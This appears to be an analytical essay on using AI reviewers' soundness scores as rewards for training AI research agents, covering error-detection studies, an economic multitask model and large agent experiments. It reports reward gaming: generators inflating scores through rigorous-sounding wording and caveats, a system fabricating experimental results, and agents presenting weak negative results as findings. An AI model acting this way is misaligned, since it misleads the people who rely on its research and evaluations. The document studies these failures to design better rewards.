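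This gave 391 flawed versions of 133 papers. As a control, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences or a different layout. They ran twelve reviewing systems on every version. Some used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Phi-4, and others were specialised reviewers built on models of similar age.

Faulty reasoning had no statistically significant effect on any system's overall score, on how positive its comments were, or on how much it said about soundness. To check that the test could detect an effect, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the fault and lowered its score. That reviewer showed clear effects on all three measures. It scored 1.70 on their scale of how strongly a reviewer reacts to faults compared with its usual variation, while the best real system scored 0.13.

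The harmless edits, to things like spelling and layout, changed the reviews a great deal. In a sample of 48 papers, between 27% and 57% of the distinct points in a system's reviews of the two versions appeared in both reviews. The effect of a real fault would have to be distinguishable from this variation.

Dycke and Gurevych's edits were not perfect, although three researchers who checked a sample judged that 90% of the sampled edits did compromise the paper's soundness. No human reviewers read the flawed papers, and busy reviewers might have missed many of the same faults. The study measured the overall score and the text of the reviews but not the soundness score, which might have fallen while the overall score stayed the same. The lack of any change in comments about soundness makes that less likely.

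#### Newer results

The models in that study are old, and newer results are better but uneven. Fang and colleagues reused 115 of the flawed papers to test ProReviewer, which gathers evidence from a paper before writing a review. It identified the fault in 27% of them, the highest rate of any system they tested. The reviewer from AI Scientist-v2, running on a much larger Qwen 3.5 model, identified 21%. ProReviewer sometimes noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

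Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR 2026 submissions. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12% of them. When the models read only the text, their average ratings also stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for submissions whose human ratings averaged anywhere from 3.4 to 6.8. Letting Qwen see the figures raised its ratings by 0.5 to 0.9 points and cut its detection rate from 11% to 6%.

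In the most recent test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) included stronger models. They inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors were of four types: wrong mathematics, inconsistent numbers, misreported citations and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. The table gives the share of errors that each reviewer found in the machine learning papers, first when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and then when given detailed instructions on what to check.

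| Reviewer | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools (Claude Code) | 34% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |

Two small reviewer models did far worse. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.7% of the errors, and a reviewer built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found 2.8%. This matters for rewards because a small model trained on past reviews is the cheapest way to score thousands of drafts. We can't tell from this test whether the small size or the training on human reviews caused the poor results.

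The 81% does not show that AI reviewers can judge soundness. The inserted errors include typos, and Zubeldia and colleagues left out inadequate experiments and missing controls, which have no clear right answer but make up much of what a soundness score should cover. A number that contradicts a table is easier to find than a conclusion that goes slightly too far, which may be why ProReviewer's 27% looks so low. The two studies also used different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the difference in faults.

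### What this means for a soundness reward

Whether a soundness score is a good reward depends on how much it rises when the research improves compared with when only the wording does. Suppose a reviewer takes one point off the soundness score for each fault it notices. If it notices 27% of faults, fixing one raises the score by 0.27 on average. In Li and colleagues' data, the version of a paper that stressed its evidence scored 0.16 to 0.23 higher on soundness than the version that played it down. The change in wording would then raise the score more than half as much as fixing a fault, and rewording a paper usually takes much less work than repairing an experiment. If the reviewer notices 81% of faults, fixing one raises the score roughly four times as much as the change in wording. These figures mix different reviewers and kinds of fault, and the one-point penalty is an assumption because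 none of these studies measured how much a fault lowers the soundness score.

False alarms reduce the reward for fixing a fault. If a reviewer makes the same complaint after the fault is fixed, the generator has no incentive to fix it, as with the text-only referees in Bichler and Gopal's example. Before using a soundness model as a reward, a developer should therefore compare its scores for the same paper with and without a fault, and for the same paper in confident and cautious wording.

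#### Asking for specific checks

Instructions help when they name a check to perform. Li and colleagues' strict instructions mostly made reviewers harsher. When Alharbi added an instruction to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and tables, and claims about figures with the figures themselves, the detection rate rose from 12% to 22%. Zubeldia and colleagues' detailed instructions raised detection on machine learning papers by 17 to 40 percentage points.

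Tools also help, but a reviewer may not use them unless it has to. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper without running any calculations and found 29% of the errors. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran Python scripts and found 61% of all errors and 91% of the numerical ones. It still never looked up a cited paper, although it had access to them. Skepthical, built by Zubeldia and colleagues, always retrieves the cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Retrieval gave it no advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

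Checks can also be wrong. Of the mathematical errors that the stronger reviewing systems reported in unaltered machine learning papers, 67% were false alarms, compared with 30% in astrophysics. A reward that deducted points for every reported error would discourage a generator from including mathematics. Skepthical's overall false-alarm rate was low, at 4% on machine learning papers, but this result may be partly circular because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the mathematical complaints.

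#### Scoring claims one at a time

A developer could go further and replace the general soundness score with checks on individual claims. One model would list the paper's main claims and the evidence for each. Others would check whether the evidence exists, whether the numbers agree and whether the claim goes beyond them. The reward would be the share of claims that pass, weighted toward the central ones. PaperCritic's checks on individual criticisms are a step in this direction. Confident wording would have less influence on this score, because the checking models would be given a claim and a table instead of a persuasive introduction.

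The list of claims would need checking as well. When Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o-mini extract findings, conclusions and results from papers, researchers judged 77% of the extracted items accurate. Newer models probably do better, but a generator could learn to phrase its claims so that the extractor misses the doubtful ones. Rewarding the share of claims that pass would also encourage fewer and safer claims, so the developer would still need a separate reward for contribution.

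Dycke and Gurevych suggest testing reviewers on several harmless variants of each paper and reporting the average. A developer could do the same for the reward by having another model write a few plain versions of each draft and averaging their soundness scores. This would cancel some of the random variation from spelling and layout. It would also remove some of the benefit of assertive framing, as long as the plain versions didn't copy it.

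All of these checks except the citation lookups mostly compare parts of a paper with each other. CycleResearcher made up its experimental results, and a generator that does this carefully can produce tables, conclusions and an abstract that all agree. The reviewer can catch this only by getting the code and data and rerunning at least some of the experiments.

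## Whether rewarding soundness reduces polishing or redirects it

Rerunning a paper's experiments makes its soundness score harder to game, but any reward changes what a generator works on. If polishing the paper no longer raises the score, the generator may do better research. It may also find other ways to raise the score that do little to help readers.

### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists call this a multitask problem. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure some parts of a job precisely and others poorly or not at all. If the parts compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. If the neglected part matters enough, a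 flat wage can work better than a bonus. The employer can also assign the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another.

When used as a reward, a review score that responds to polish draws effort away from the research. Rewarding soundness alone may fix that, but it gives no credit for the importance of the research.

### Bichler and Gopal's model

Bichler and Gopal apply the multitask argument to journals. In their model, an author chooses an amount of substance, $x$, and an amount of polish, $y$. Each unit of substance earns a reward $a$ and each unit of polish earns $b$. For an author of capability 1, producing them costs

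$$\tfrac12\left(cx^2 + 2rxy + ky^2\right),$$

where $c$ is the cost of substance, $k$ is the cost of polish, and $r$ is how strongly the two compete for the author's time. Because of the squares, each extra unit costs more than the last. The author adds substance until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, and does the same with polish, so

$$cx + ry = a, \qquad rx + ky = b.$$

Solving these gives

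$$x = \frac{ka - rb}{ck - r^2}, \qquad y = \frac{cb - ra}{ck - r^2}.$$

Suppose $c = 1$, $r = 0.2$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. These numbers are illustrative, although 0.4 is close to the ratio of the presentation coefficient to the contribution coefficient in the ICLR regressions. That ratio isn't a causal estimate. When polish takes as much effort as substance ($k = 1$), the author produces 0.96 units of substance and 0.21 of polish. If AI reduces the effort polish takes to $k = 0.25$, substance falls to 0.81 and polish rises to 0.95, even though reviewers still reward the same things.

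AI also makes coding and data analysis easier, which has the opposite effect. If $c$ halves to 0.5 while $k$ falls to 0.25, substance rises to 2.0 and polish drops to zero. Bichler and Gopal expect this benefit to run out, because they assume that AI doesn't make it easier to find and interpret an original idea.

#### When reviewers do more harm than good

Bichler and Gopal compare a journal with a platform that runs the same automatic checks but has no human reviewers. The reviewers add a reward for substance and, if polish sways them, a reward for polish as well. Let $t$ be the added reward for polish divided by the added reward for substance. The journal gets more substance from authors than the platform does if and only if

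$$t < \frac{k}{r}.$$

In the example, the limit is 5 at $k = 1$ and 1.25 at $k = 0.25$. Reviewers with $t = 2$, who add twice as much reward for polish as for substance, would therefore help when polishing is hard ($k = 1$) and do harm when it is easy ($k = 0.25$).

The limit is stricter if polish is a burden in itself, for instance because readers have to see through it. If a unit of polish does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a unit of substance does good, the limit becomes

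$$\frac{k + \lambda r}{r + \lambda c}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k = 0.25$, it is 0.5 instead of 1.25.

It is unclear whether real reviewers exceed the limit. Bichler and Gopal give an example in which reviewers do, but polish there takes only 1/250 as much effort as substance. In that example, the journal gets 0.754 units of substance and the platform gets 0.769. If polish takes slightly more effort, 1/200 as much as substance, the journal gets more than the platform, 0.862 to 0.816. Bichler and Gopal present the example as a possibility, not as the usual case.

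#### What it costs to ignore presentation

In Bichler and Gopal's model, reviewers may reward polish more as it becomes easier to produce, because capable authors produce more of both substance and polish, so polish still indicates who is capable. In one of their examples, the cost parameter for polish falls from 2 to 0.3, and the weight on polish that best predicts substance rises from 0.03 to 0.45 times the weight on the reviewer's own reading of the substance. A developer who keeps retraining a reward model on recent reviews therefore can't assume that it will come to reward polish less. The best weight on polish does fall to zero if every author reaches the same ceiling of polish, and it can turn negative if enough marginal papers are more polished than the genuine ones.

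A journal that committed to ignoring presentation would lose a clue to a paper's substance. Suppose authors produce 0.90 units of substance and 0.48 of polish per unit of capability. Suppose also that capability, the error in a reviewer's reading, and the part of presentation unrelated to capability, such as a native speaker's fluency, each have a variance of 1. A reviewer who predicts substance from the reading alone then has a mean squared error of 0.45, about 13% higher than the 0.40 of a reviewer who also uses presentation. If more careful reading cuts the variance of the reading error to 0.25, ignoring presentation raises the prediction error by only about 5%.

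In return, authors do more substantive work, and the gain is larger when polishing takes little effort. Cutting $b$ by 0.1 adds 0.02 units of substance at $k = 1$ and almost 0.10 at $k = 0.25$.

A developer probably loses less than a journal does by ignoring presentation. Good writing helps a journal tell strong authors from weak ones, but the drafts in a training group all come from the same generator. Differences in their presentation may be mostly chance and a poor guide to which draft has the better research.

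### How much a soundness reward reduces polish

In this model, replacing the overall recommendation with a soundness score lowers $b$. How far $b$ falls depends on how much wording still affects the score. The table keeps $c = 1$, $r = 0.2$ and $a = 1$.

| Reward | $k$ | $b$ | Substance | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation, costly polish | 1 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Overall recommendation, cheap polish | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
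| Soundness with high spillover, cheap polish | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Soundness with low spillover, cheap polish | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 |

With high spillover, the soundness reward halves the amount of polish and recovers a little over half of the lost substance. With low spillover, polishing stops, as it does at any $b$ of 0.2 or less, because polish then adds no more reward than spending the same time on substance would. A soundness score can therefore remove the incentive to polish even if wording still affects it somewhat.

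That result depends on polish taking time away from research. A language model can reword an abstract in seconds, so $r$ may be close to zero for an AI generator. At $r = 0$, substance stays at 1 whatever the reward for polish, but any positive $b$ still produces some polish. With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.25$, the amount of polish is 0.4, and this can determine which draft scores highest.

The example also assumes that the soundness score responds to substance as strongly as the overall recommendation does. If the reviewer misses many faults, $a$ falls too. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.3$ and polish that takes little effort, the author produces 0.31 units of substance and 0.95 of polish, which is worse than under the overall recommendation. The tests with inserted errors suggest that this could happen, since the share of faults that AI reviewers noticed varied widely between models and kinds of fault.

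Training makes whatever raised the reward more common, without the generator weighing costs as an author would. The result therefore depends on how often a useful change appears among the drafts. Better wording probably appears more often than a better experiment, which has a similar effect to a low $k$. The model can therefore indicate the direction of the effects but not their size.

### Where the effort can go instead

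Stopping one kind of polish doesn't guarantee that the effort goes into better research, because there are at least four other ways to raise a soundness score.

A generator can make a paper look rigorous by adding statistical vocabulary, a long section on limitations and a paragraph on robustness. Some of these additions help readers, but listing a flawed experiment's limitations doesn't fix it. Similarly, the AI reviewer that Ryu and colleagues rewarded for sound criticism learned to phrase most of its points as requests.

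It can run extra experiments of little value. Paper B, from the earlier example, rests on one experiment with one small model. Nine more experiments on similar small models might persuade a reviewer to raise its soundness score from 2 to 3. But if the main doubt is whether the explanation holds for large models, they would barely address it. Rerunning the code wouldn't expose the problem, because the experiments are real and the results are correct.

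The generator can narrow its claims, as Paper B could. The score alone doesn't show whether the generator dropped a claim that went beyond the evidence or one that was worth testing.

An agent rewarded for soundness can also choose safer questions, with answers that are nearly certain in advance. Agents may already lean this way without such a reward. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites work in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, though the models used are no longer current. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers that had not been calibrated against human decisions judged the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and rated them low on novelty and generality.

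A developer can limit the advantage of choosing an easier question by comparing only drafts that answer the same question. Following Holmström and Milgrom's suggestion of dividing the work, people or a separate system rewarded for importance choose the question, and the generator is responsible only for answering it well. Small changes in the assignment may have a large effect. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the kind of research produced changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area.

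### Splitting substance into soundness and contribution

Bichler and Gopal's model can't detect a move to safer questions. Their "substance" includes careful execution and good judgment about what to study, so a generator that replaces an important question with a trivial one and tests it more carefully may produce the same $x$. They note that their measure of output is about effort and is separate from scientific significance.

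To show what this leaves out, a small extension splits substance into work on soundness and work on contribution, each with a cost of 1. The cost of polish stays at 0.25, and each pair of activities competes with a strength of 0.2. The table shows what an author would produce under three rewards.

| Reward per unit of soundness, contribution and polish | Soundness | Contribution | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
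| 0.6, 1 and 0.4 (like an overall recommendation) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1, 0 and 0.1 (soundness only) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 1 and 0.1 (soundness and contribution) | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0 |

The soundness reward stops the polishing, but it also stops work on contribution, and total substance falls from 1.09 to 1.00. A real generator wouldn't stop that work entirely, since it starts with habits learned from human papers, but the reward would still push it in that direction. Rewarding both soundness and contribution, with little spillover, improves the work on both and still stops the polishing.

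The last row may be too optimistic, because rewording raised contribution scores at least as much as soundness scores in the tests on AI reviewers. If the reward for polish is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the amounts in that row become 0.39, 0.89 and 0.18, all still better than those for the overall recommendation.

A contribution reward also needs a judge that can recognise a valuable idea. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had automated judges rate human and AI-generated hypotheses for 5,000 research puzzles. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 for novelty and the human ones 6.2, while human hypotheses scored only slightly higher on feasibility and probability. The paper treats this as a tendency of the judges, not as proof that the AI hypotheses were more novel. Earlier tests described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also give some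 reason for caution about such scores. Reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once experts carried out the ideas.

Bichler and Gopal argue for ignoring presentation, which is different from rewarding only soundness. They suggest a "contribution-first" review form. Before giving a recommendation, reviewers would have to write down what the paper adds, why that matters and what evidence backs it up. If unclear writing gets in the way, reviewers would name the claims or evidence they can't assess. A developer could give an AI reviewer the same instructions, so that clear writing counts only where it affects what the reviewer can check.

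### The experiment with 936 AI agents

The largest experiment on autonomous research so far did not reward soundness, but its results showed the pattern that such a reward might be expected to produce. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the experiment's preprint, released by Ahmad and colleagues in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies with code and data, mostly about open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

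Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (how well claims match the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
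| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' lead on rigour is about five times as large as their deficit on novelty. A second comparison showed a much larger novelty deficit. It covered the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning (how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones) and 166 major-conference papers on the same subject. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Some of the gap is unsurprising because conferences had already selected the human papers. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test environments they had built themselves and proposed no solution, an approach that allows careful work with little risk of failure.

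Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer novel concepts. The averages support this, but the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly overall from the human preprints. The procedure may therefore matter more than any general tendency of AI agents, and a developer could require such a procedure without rewarding soundness.

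The rigour ratings may also partly reflect how rigorous the text looks, since the Gemini models read only the papers. Other findings from the experiment fit poorly with a two-point lead on claim calibration. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A journal that the agents founded flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 text-only AI judges on papers with scrambled words, and all of them failed.

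Running the code was more informative. One agent turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A reward for surviving these scripts would be much harder to earn through wording. Ruling out a serious objection has some value even when the conclusion holds. But a generator rewarded equally for every answer could end up doing extra work of little value, because about half of the major criticisms and most of the minor ones did not change the conclusion.

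The experiment can't show whether a soundness reward would widen the gap between rigour and novelty, because its agents were not trained on soundness scores or compared with agents trained on something else.

One smaller result bears more directly on how rewards affect research. In controlled trials, agents that could see the others' scores clustered around whichever approach led early and explored less. The trials involved no training, but they suggest that scores can narrow the range of research even when they measure something worthwhile.

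### Two case studies with expert graders

Agents did much worse when experts on the exact question graded them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to language models, and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

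| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both are clear rejections. Each paper scored a point lower on quality, the criterion closest to soundness, than on originality, the reverse of the pattern among the 936 agents. The reviewers found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. These results can't overturn the larger comparison, because there are only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But they are a reason not to treat "rigorous but unoriginal" as a fixed trait of AI research, especially since the higher marks for rigour came from AI models that read only the text.

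Reviewers also called the agents' writing dense and unclear and had trouble telling what mattered, so these agents had not traded research for polish. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for language models and stopped with hours left. In Bichler and Gopal's model, polish is harmful mainly because it competes with substance for limited time, but these agents did not use all the time they had. Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgment about what makes research publishable, among other failures.

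How the agents responded to criticism is more relevant to a soundness reward. They sent drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. A soundness reward that gives credit for caveats would reinforce this habit. Giving credit only for new evidence would avoid this, but it requires distinguishing new evidence from caveats. The text-only referees in the 936-agent experiment had trouble doing so, and the agent who edited the journal complained that they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

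The case studies also show that a generator can switch to an easier version of a question that someone else fixed in advance. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, decided that the hypotheses were false, and presented weak negative results as findings. To prevent this, a developer could specify what evidence would count as an answer, for example by requiring tests on particular datasets or models.

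Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Fable 5. Neither this experiment nor the larger one trained the agents on the scores, so the studies show how agents respond to reviews but not how training on the scores would change their behavior.

### The missing comparison

No published training run appears to have compared an overall reward with criterion rewards on the same paper generator. CycleResearcher learned only from overall scores. The generator with separate controllers for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness had no counterpart trained on reviewers' overall ratings. The two systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to mean much.

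The closest experiments train models that write reviews. Ryu and colleagues compared a reward for each criticism, based partly on its soundness, with a single reward for the whole review. The version with the single reward scored 45.1 on their main measure, and the other 37.1. But the two versions also generated reviews differently, one all at once and the other point by point, so the reward may not explain the gap. *REM-CTX* (2026) trains a reviewer on a sum of rewards for review quality, format and agreement with additional information about a paper's figures and novelty. It compares this reviewer with a system that has several quality rewards but no agreement rewards. A review generator can't choose a safer research question or run an unnecessary experiment, so neither study can show whether a soundness reward would lead a paper generator to do either.

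A direct test would train three identical copies of a generator with the same computing budget: one on the overall recommendation, one on soundness alone, and one on soundness and contribution together. Reviewers not involved in training would then score the papers, and other researchers would rerun the experiments. If soundness scores rose but the results replicated no more often, the generator would have learned to make its papers look rigorous.

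Safer questions and narrower claims are harder to detect. Researchers could fix the question and the standard of evidence in half of the tasks and let the generator choose its own question in the other half. If the soundness-trained copy did well in both halves but chose much less important questions when it could, the reward would have redirected effort as the multitask argument predicts. Researchers would have to judge the importance of the questions before seeing the papers, because a well-executed study can make a question seem more important than it is.
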